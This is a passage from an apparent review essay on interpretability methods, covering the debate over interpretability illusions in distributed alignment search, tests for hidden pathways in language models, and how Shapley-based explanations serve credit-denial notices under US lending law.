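In the block, patching one direction removed almost half the preference, while patching the whole block slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect depended on its disconnected part. The main state has no fully disconnected directions, so for that column Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the three main name-copying components, which made little difference.

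They even found an effective direction in the block after replacing its weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist without the block having learned anything about names. They therefore expect to find such directions in most MLP blocks between two communicating components.

Peter Hase and others had found that editing a layer can change a fact even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. A similar experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, may explain why. They show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant route, so a successful edit doesn't reveal where the fact was stored.

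### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the block's direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as real facts about how a network represents information.

Their first objection is that the test in the table's last row, which removes a direction's disconnected part and checks whether the effect survives, can reject a sound direction. In the three-number network, Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the sound direction. But this direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves the output unchanged because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the test.

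That result depends on how the remainder is scaled. The remainder is shorter than 1, which weakens the patch, and the code by Makelov and colleagues rescales it to length 1. Rescaling restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the result worse. The test still fails, because the misleading direction also reaches 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the sound one 20%. The test can't distinguish the two directions here because the output depends on only one direction of the state. It has more directions to use in GPT-2, where the block passes on 768 numbers.

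Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to need explaining. Patching along the block's direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as about 50% on the scale in the table, although the model would behave the same. In this experiment, however, the model typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction on that scale brings the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, and that three with this much influence would reliably change the answer.

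The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so it may simply insert the other answer. Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work for any other fact.

The two groups agree on where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching a direction in the main state after layer 8 changed about 70% of the predictions, while patching one in the block changed about 4%. The groups disagree about what the block's direction means. The block may play no part in the task, or it may contain two signals that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. The −8% result for the whole block is consistent with both explanations.

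Makelov and colleagues admit they have no general definition of the true mechanism. They prefer the first account because near-perfect cancellation in block after block would be surprising and random weights give the same result. This is a good argument about how GPT-2 chose "Mary", but, as Wu and colleagues say, the direction is still a real discovery about what the network could do in an altered state.

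### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues asked whether common interventions produce unnatural states in practice. They examined DAS and two other methods. One adds the average difference between two groups of states, and the other rebuilds a state from the features of a sparse autoencoder. With all three, the altered states differed from natural ones more than natural states differed from each other. They compared whole collections of states, so the result doesn't show what share of individual patches produces unnatural states.

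They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation a researcher is making a claim about. A change along a disconnected direction is one example. If later layers respond only to a value's sign, another example is a patch that lowers the value from 3 to 1 in a state where 1 never occurs, because the network behaves exactly as before.

A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for real inputs. Grant and colleagues build a network that adds up the activity of three units and chooses class A if the total is positive. The two real inputs of class A score 0.25 and 0.5, through the first and second units. The two real inputs of class B score 0, and the third unit is inactive for all four inputs. Adding the average difference between A and B to the B states raises their scores to 0.5 and 0.25, so the network assigns both to A. The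 0.5 comes entirely from the third unit, even though the experiment seems to have found the direction that separates the classes.

When Grant and colleagues move that patched state to the nearest point between the two A states, its score falls to 0. They take this to confirm that the patch worked only because the state was unnatural. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the nearest point is the exact average of the two A states, which no input in the example produces either.

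A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the third unit's activity makes no difference to the answer in most contexts. In others, it adds to a signal from the surrounding text that would be too weak to matter alone, and together they push the model towards a third class. A researcher would have to test the patch in every possible context to rule this out.

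Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. An engineer who only wants to change a model's answers may not care which units produce the change, but a researcher who wants to explain the model's ordinary behaviour does.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they collect natural states that already have the values the patch is supposed to create, and average them to get a target h\*. The penalty for a patched state ĥ is

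½ ‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h\*)

which is smallest when the two states coincide. (Grant had proposed this loss earlier in 2025.) In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small amount of the penalty made patched states more natural without making the patches less successful. Grant and colleagues then restricted the penalty to the directions that DAS had learned, and tested this version on simulated data with ten classes. Compared with ordinary DAS training, it cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of patches still succeeded. The directions also worked better on classes absent from training.

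The penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious divergence, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues acknowledge having no principled way to tell which divergences are pernicious for a given claim.

### Why distance from natural states is a poor guide

Measuring how far a patched state lies from natural ones is an obvious check, but it can go wrong, as the three-number network shows. All the network's natural states have the form (x, 0, x), and each patch in the table copies something from the run with x = 5 into the run with x = 1.

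| What the patch copies | Patched state | Output | Distance from nearest natural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.83 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.83 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.45 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The misleading patch in the third row is closer to the natural states than the sound patch in the second. The patch in the first row is as far from the natural states as the sound one, yet it has no effect. Distance includes every departure from the natural states, but only some of those departures affect the output.

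In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found the same problem in language models. Because nobody knows which patches succeed for the right reason in an ordinary model, they planted hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit becomes active only when the model's internal state goes further in some direction than it does on any test prompt, so the models behave normally on those prompts. If a patch succeeds with the pathways on and fails with them off, its success was misleading.

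Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing the right verb form ("The keys near the cabinet are") and choosing between "he" and "she". They then asked how well various tests separate misleading successes from sound ones.

Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, first records the range of activity of each neuron downstream of the patch in natural runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the patched run with each of these neurons held within its range, and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. A variant first moves the neurons' activity towards combinations that occur in natural runs.

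The table gives the range of results across models and tasks. A score of 1 means the test ranks every misleading success above every sound one, and 0.5 is chance. In the first column, the pathway pushes at least some neurons outside their normal range. In the second, every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination of their values is unusual.

| Test | Neurons outside normal range | Only the combination unusual |
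|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, with combinations adjusted | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Simple distance usually did worse than chance because misleading patches tended to look more natural than sound ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, while a sound success often requires a larger one. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much states normally vary in each direction, did well for some models and badly for others.

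*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying the models that score responses during chatbot training. The library labels a patch pernicious if the patched state has a large Mahalanobis distance and the patch has a large effect. But a sound patch should also have a large effect, so the second condition doesn't help separate sound patches from pernicious ones.

The high scores for Hidden-Pathway Contribution in the first column result partly from the design. Some planted pathways consist of new units that are always at 0 in natural runs. Holding these units within their normal range amounts to switching them off, which is also how Liu and Chen identify misleading successes. They call these cases a sanity check and treat the second column as the real test. In that column, adjusting the combinations helped in most cases, but no test worked reliably for the "he" or "she"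 task in Qwen2.5-7B.

DAS also tends to find hidden pathways when they exist. Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways of the more visible kind. On the "he" or "she" task, most of the effect came from the planted pathways in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. A high success rate is therefore no evidence that DAS has found the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied mostly on the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases.

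In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes of ordinary patching methods depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This offers limited reassurance, because the same criterion caught at most 2.6% of misleading successes on planted pathways where only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

Liu and Chen found some suspicious cases in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B by barring DAS from both the direction it would normally choose and the direction along which states vary most. With this restriction, 49 of DAS's 154 successes on the verb task depended heavily on out-of-range activity. These cases are unconfirmed because there is no planted answer to check them against.

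### Comparing a direction with the whole state

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares effects rather than distances, as Makelov and colleagues did with the −8% and the 46.7%. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from that place. If a learned direction has a larger effect, the difference has to be explained.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if a researcher divides a state into parts at right angles and patches each part separately, the effects sum to the effect of copying the whole state. This is exact only for small changes. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other parts together push the output the opposite way. For example, suppose the runs differ by (1, 0) and the output rises at the same rate with both numbers. Copying the whole state then raises the output by 1. Patching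 along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, and patching along the direction at right angles to that lowers it by 0.207. If the output instead depends only on the second number, copying the whole state does nothing, but patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises the output by 1/2. This second case is the construction by Makelov and colleagues with c = 1.

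The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours directions like these. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 78 tasks in six models with up to about a billion parameters, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. Copying the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them (90%). In one film review, copying the whole state at the word "cherished" moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's verdict about 10% as much as replacing the entire review did, while copying only the learned direction moved it 86% as much.

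At 4,300 places, the learned direction had an effect, but copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of the direction's effects at these places were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead of maximising the direction's own effect, most of the excess disappeared, which is good evidence that the training objective caused it.

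However, an excess doesn't always mean that the mechanism is wrong. In GPT-2's main state, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound also had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. The comparison also fails to flag the misleading direction in the three-number network, because that direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz say they measure the size of an effect and leave open whether the excess is an illusion or reveals something latent in the network.

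Copying a whole state at one word can also create an unnatural mixture, because the other words keep their states from the run being modified. In Pythia-410M, copying the states at only the adjective and the verb of a review had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole review. Copying a layer's states at every word avoids this mixture, because everything afterwards is then identical to the run the states came from, but it can't show which word mattered.

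In ordinary models, Liu and Chen rarely found out-of-range activity, while Tanyel and Ayvaz found an excess almost everywhere. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two 2026 papers looked in different places. Liu and Chen's test covers only MLP neurons at the last word, but much of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found runs through attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. At the 4,300 places where the whole state had no significant effect, keeping attention as it was in the original run removed 75% of the learned directions' total effect. A misleading direction could still pass both tests if it kept every neuron within its normal range and had no more effect than the whole state.

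## Stating the question before choosing the method

Conditional value functions, masked training and penalties on unnatural patches all repair a method that someone has already chosen. An alternative is to first write down what the reader of the explanation needs to find out, then choose a calculation. Credit denials in the United States are a good test of this approach because the law determines who must receive an explanation and, to some extent, what it must contain.

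### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. Under the text reproduced in *Reg B Adverse Action*, a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient.

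The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

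The notice that ECOA requires must give the reasons for the lender's own decision. A separate law requires lenders that used a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it. The CFPB warns that this list does not satisfy ECOA, even when it is correct, because it explains the applicant's score rather than the lender's decision.

The CFPB describes two methods lenders may use to select the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either.

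The two averages can lead to different reasons. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 100.

| Factor | Rejected applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Current debts | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 35 | 32 | 37 |
| Total | 90 | 102 | 120 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost 10 points on debts and 5 on credit history, so debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost 20 points on credit history and 8 on debts, so credit history is the main reason. Both answers are accurate, and the CFPB accepts both. For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed. The two sets of values differ only in whose records fill in the absent features.

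Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. That is true of a traditional scorecard, but in a neural network the effect of a debt may depend on the applicant's credit history. The lender then needs a rule for dividing joint effects among the factors, and the CFPB's examples don't provide one.

### The law after 2025

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on notices about decisions made with complex algorithms. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to these notices. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, and *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The duty survived because it comes from the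 statute and Regulation B, and the circular had only explained it.

A change to Regulation B itself could have been more serious. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which amends the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Under the new rule, ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims, which challenge policies that are neutral on their face but affect a protected group more heavily. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), gives the effective date as July 21, 2026. Shanklin and colleagues report that the rule left in place the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

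The rule affects which questions about a model matter legally. An auditor who finds only that a lender's model approves fewer women than men has evidence for a kind of claim that the CFPB no longer recognises under ECOA. It still matters legally whether the lender treated a woman differently because of her sex. Shanklin and colleagues trace the notices to Congress's hope that lenders would be less likely to discriminate in this way if they had to explain their decisions. Congress also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so they could improve or correct errors.

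### An approved profile as the reference

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) compares a rejected applicant with a profile that the model would approve, and divides the difference between the two outputs among the features. The output is the log odds of default, so a higher value means a greater predicted risk. All the researchers worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

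The shares are Shapley values with the approved profile as the fixed baseline. The bank then names the features with the largest shares. The calculation runs the model once for every combination of features, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable for up to about 20 features.

Mixing two people's records can produce combinations unlike any in the data, and Nair and colleagues warn that the model is unreliable on them. Their remedy is to switch closely related features together. They demonstrated this on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features modelled on credit bureau data, and a neural network that predicted default. They rejected anyone with a predicted risk above 25%. The approved profile had a predicted risk of 1.6%, with each feature at its 75th percentile after the features were oriented as the analysis required. The table shows how two rejected applicants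 differed from this profile, in log odds.

| Group of features | Applicant with 29% risk | Applicant with 86% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit account | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Overdue accounts | 0 | 4.476 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Credit utilization | 0.018 | −0.018 |

Grouping changes the notice as well as the inputs. Without it, the two largest values for the applicant with 86% risk were 1.850 for the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue and 1.712 for the total amount overdue. A notice with two reasons would have covered missed payments twice and omitted credit age, which had a value of 1.565. The lender also can't get the grouped values by adding the separate ones. The separate values for the three measures of overdue debt add up to 4.546, but their grouped value is 4.476 because the model responds to features in combination.

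However, grouping features makes a notice less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that a large value for a group of credit card features doesn't show whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant looking for an error in the record would want to know which.

### How the profile changes the question

The applicant with 29% risk narrowly missed approval. Their log odds were −0.88, only 0.22 above the 25% limit, which corresponds to −1.10. But the attribution divides up the whole distance of 3.24 between this applicant and the profile with a 1.6% risk. About 93% of that distance is between an applicant who would just have passed and a very safe one.

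Credit age ranks first in that comparison. But three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, and the model's average response to inquiries was nearly linear, so each accounted for about 0.34. One fewer inquiry would probably have changed the decision. A notice listing two reasons would mention inquiries, but the applicant would not learn from it how small a change was needed.

Nair and colleagues treat the choice of profile as a practical matter and write that their method works with any reference point, which is true of the arithmetic. Their options include the common practice of setting every feature near its best value, the median of each feature, and the approved point closest to the applicant. Comparing the applicant with the closest approved point would show the smallest changes that lead to approval, but that point's position depends on an estimated boundary. It also differs between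 applicants, which makes it harder to explain to many customers. If an applicant can change only some features, the search can be limited to those.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile near the approval limit. A denial notice explains why the lender denied an applicant rather than approving them, and a narrowly approved applicant shows what approval required. They also cite the CFPB's comparison with applicants who barely passed. This only partly supports their case, because the CFPB equally accepts a comparison with all applicants, many of whom may be far from the limit. The notice's educational purpose is a better argument, because a distant profile serves that purpose badly.

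*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, which takes its reference values from real applicants who passed, makes a related point about completeness. An exact sum shows that the attributions account for the chosen comparison, but not that the comparison was the right one.

Constraining the model can help the attribution answer the applicant's question. Nair and colleagues constrained their network so that predicted risk could only rise with features such as overdue accounts and inquiries. If such a feature has a positive value in the attribution, the applicant must have more of it than the approved profile, and reducing it can't raise the risk. The sign is therefore guaranteed to give the right direction, a guarantee that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out for unconstrained models. This guarantee covered six of the ten features. Predicted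 risk could still rise or fall with balances and utilization.

### When two factors act together

Even with a good profile, the rule for dividing joint effects can leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four adverse factors. A short credit history and high utilization raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise them by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

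The Shapley rule splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and utilization get 2 each. A notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. If the applicant's log odds were 3.5 above the limit, correcting one of the omitted factors would lead to approval, but correcting one of the named factors would not. If the utilization figure was a mistake by the credit bureau, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

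Ranking each factor by what happens when it alone changes can also fail, as Shanklin and colleagues show. Suppose the penalty applies if either factor is adverse, instead of only when both are. When both are adverse, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, because the other still triggers it. If the penalty is again 4, the results are as follows.

| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Effect of correcting it alone, if the penalty needs both factors | Effect of correcting it alone, if either factor is enough |
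|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, so they don't show whether correcting the utilization would remove the whole penalty or none of it. Changing one factor at a time does distinguish the cases. But when either factor alone is enough to cause the penalty, ranking factors by these single changes produces a notice that lists missed payments and inquiries and omits the largest penalty in the applicant's record.

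A lender could avoid this problem by listing all four factors, which is within the number the CFPB considers helpful. With more adverse factors or a shorter notice, it would have to choose which to list. It could also run the model with pairs of factors corrected and tell the applicant that credit history and utilization count together. Regulation B doesn't require that much detail.

The case for the Shapley rule is that it counts each joint effect once. The effects of single changes add up to 13.5 when the penalty requires both factors and 5.5 when either is enough, but the applicant is 9.5 above the profile in both cases. Counting each effect once matters if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the regulation that requires this reading, and they don't claim that single changes should replace it. They also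 show that the bank's procedure always selects the notice of a given length with the highest score on a version of faithfulness correlation. A lender could therefore report the best possible faithfulness score for a notice that omits the most useful correction.

### What people did with eight Shapley variants

A lender could leave these choices to its software if readers did equally well with every variant. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight variants on people who reviewed cases for risk. The 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, on pregnancy risk, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but about two thirds already knew Shapley values.

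For each case, participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high", except in some reviews, which had no explanation. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and marked any explanation as clear or confusing. The layout never changed, so the variants differed only in the features and numbers they displayed.

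The table gives odds ratios adjusted for case difficulty and reviewer experience. For accuracy and confidence, a value of 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, it means no difference from the average explanation.

| Source of values for absent features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Average record | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
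| Uniform draws from each feature's range | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| One random record (marginal) | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each feature from a separate random record (joint-marginal) | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Similar records (conditional) | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Altered records with a different outcome (counterfactual) | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Records with scores in a chosen range (filtered conditional) | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

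Participants found the joint-marginal variant clearest, but it is more prone to impossible inputs than the ordinary marginal rule, which takes all the absent values from one real person. When the joint-marginal rule fills in both sex and pregnancy, it can take each from a different person, so the filled-in values alone can describe a pregnant man. Finding a rule clear evidently didn't ensure that its inputs were realistic.

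The filtered variant resembles a comparison with approved applicants because it can use records with scores in an approved range. Participants rated it among the most confusing variants. This is only weak evidence against using such a comparison in credit notices, because the participants were judging cases for risk and had not been refused anything themselves.

No variant reliably improved accuracy. The estimates are uncertain enough to allow moderate effects in either direction, so the study doesn't show that explanations make no difference. Confidence rose, most with the conditional and counterfactual variants. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to rely on a model without making better decisions.

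The two variants that raised confidence most were also the least accurately computed. The researchers trained networks to approximate each variant so that they could produce explanations instantly. The top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 80% to 90% of the time on average for the other six variants, but 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual ones. Participants may therefore have gained confidence from charts that often put the wrong feature first, and we can infer little from the result about how people would respond to exact values.

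Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether standard metrics such as deletion scores, stability and sparsity (how far an explanation concentrates on a few features) predicted people's sense of clarity or confidence. None was positively associated with either, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The researchers did not report a similar test for accuracy.

A simpler reason accuracy might not improve is that the attributions explained the model's score, while the participants had to decide whether a case was really a risk. An attribution can faithfully explain a wrong score without showing that it is wrong, and participants did much worse when the score was wrong.

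### A checklist applied to one denial

Sarpong and Commey think many attribution failures occur because people use a method for a question it was not designed to answer. They consider it correct for an attribution to change with the baseline, unless the researcher hides the baseline or presents one result as the only possible one. They propose that anyone who publishes an attribution should report ten things about it.

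Five of the ten mainly concern whether the calculation is sound: the path or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, the approximation error, a check that the result depends on the trained model, and scores for faithfulness and stability. The other five are more likely to reveal a mismatch between the attribution and the reader's question. The table applies them to Nair and colleagues' applicant with 29% risk.

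| Item to report | Entry for this applicant | What the applicant still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Log odds of default | Which changes would bring the risk below the limit |
| Features and grouping | Ten features in five groups | Which feature within a group caused the problem |
| Reference | A profile with 1.6% risk | What separates the applicant from someone who barely passed |
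| Value function | Groups switch to the profile's values in every possible order | What would happen if only one group changed |
| Known failure modes | Correlated features, and mixtures of two records | Whether the mixtures resemble any real customer |

The entries all describe the calculation acceptably. Together they show that the attribution answers the question "How does this applicant differ from a very safe customer, according to the model?" An applicant who wants to know what would have led to approval needs a different reference and a calculation that uses the limit.

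Sarpong and Commey's own credit example shows a gap in the checklist. A model made of decision trees predicts default from 14 features, and the attribution compares each person with 1,000 records from the training data. The report includes an exact calculation, a successful check on the trained model, a low infidelity score under small random changes, and a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. All ten checklist items are present, but the report omits who will read the attribution and what decision it concerns.

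The checklist is intended to help people judge whether an attribution suits the user's question, but it has no item for recording that question. Adding one as the first entry would take one sentence. A risk manager who wanted to know why a customer's predicted risk was above average could then accept the example as it stands, and a rejected applicant could see at once that it was meant for someone else.

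### Formal definitions or a new programme

Haufe and colleagues, writing in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026, want more than better reporting. They think researchers should define the problem formally before designing a method, then judge the method by whether it solves that problem. Researchers now often propose a calculation first and look for uses afterwards, so nobody can prove that it gives the right answer.

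In the blood pressure example, defining the task is enough to determine whether marginal Shapley values are correct, without a general measure of faithfulness. If the task is to find features associated with a disease, the values fail because they give age credit when a correct method must give it zero. They pass if the task is instead to find the inputs that the model's formula uses, since age must then get some credit.

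Credit notices are a harder case because the definition of "principal reasons" is in dispute. It could mean "the factors with the largest shares of the difference" or "the factors whose correction would help most". Both definitions are precise, and they lead to different notices. Mathematics can show what each implies, but lenders, regulators or courts have to choose between them. Shanklin and colleagues agree that an explanation's goals should be specified, and add that the wording of the law and the purpose of the notice must help settle them. In their own example, these considerations favoured a profile near the limit but did not determine how to divide a joint effect.

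*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) has a more radical aim. XAI is the usual name for the whole field, and the paper's subtitle includes the phrases "overdue paradigm shift" and "post-XAI research directions". Haufe is one of its many authors, so people who want proper definitions for the present methods and people who want research effort to move elsewhere aren't in opposing camps, and someone can hold both views.

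How much would have to change depends on the task. A lender can already answer many of an applicant's questions by constraining its model and running it on corrected records. These steps help much less with understanding a large language model, where even the choice of features is unsettled. Sarpong and Commey list words, parts of words, whole documents and the system's instructions among the candidates, and describe attribution for such models as an open problem. An argument from language models for abandoning attribution would therefore not apply to a table of 14 loan features.

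### Exploring before there is a question

Developers cannot state the question first when they do not yet know what to ask. Until developers noticed the watermark that had misled an image classifier, they had no reason to test the classifier on images without it. They also could not have tested everything. A model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs of inputs that might act together, as well as many larger groups. A general-purpose attribution is a quick way to decide what to test.

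Mistakes also do less harm at this stage. If an attribution highlights a harmless feature, the developer loses only the time spent running one test. If it highlights a watermark, a single test can confirm a serious fault. Günther and colleagues accept the use of explanations for debugging on similar grounds. The experiment with huskies and wolves supports this use, since heat maps helped people discover that the classifier relied on the background.

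The argument applies better to high attributions than to low ones. Developers who follow up a high attribution will find out whether it was misleading, but they won't find out if they ignore a feature because its attribution is near zero. In earlier examples, features with an attribution of exactly zero changed the output. An exploratory search should therefore use attributions to find features to investigate, but never to rule any out.

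Developers can measure how well an attribution method finds shortcuts by planting some. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and others for text classifiers, in which researchers insert a shortcut into the training data, such as a word that reveals the label. The researchers confirm that the trained model uses the shortcut, then check whether the attribution ranks that word near the top. The planted shortcut provides a correct answer to compare with, which human opinions about the text can't do. Finding a planted word is weaker evidence that the method can find other kinds of faults, such as a response to a combination of words that are each harmless alone.

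When the suspicion is confirmed, attributions can help with the repair. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, who had people mark irrelevant inputs and then penalised the model during training for large gradients with respect to those inputs. By then the developers have a definite question, whether the model still responds to the marked inputs, and they can answer it by changing those inputs and rerunning the model.

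Disagreement between methods is useful in exploration because each method may point to something the others miss. It is a hazard in a credit notice because a lender that can choose among several defensible attributions can choose the one whose reasons are least likely to attract a complaint.
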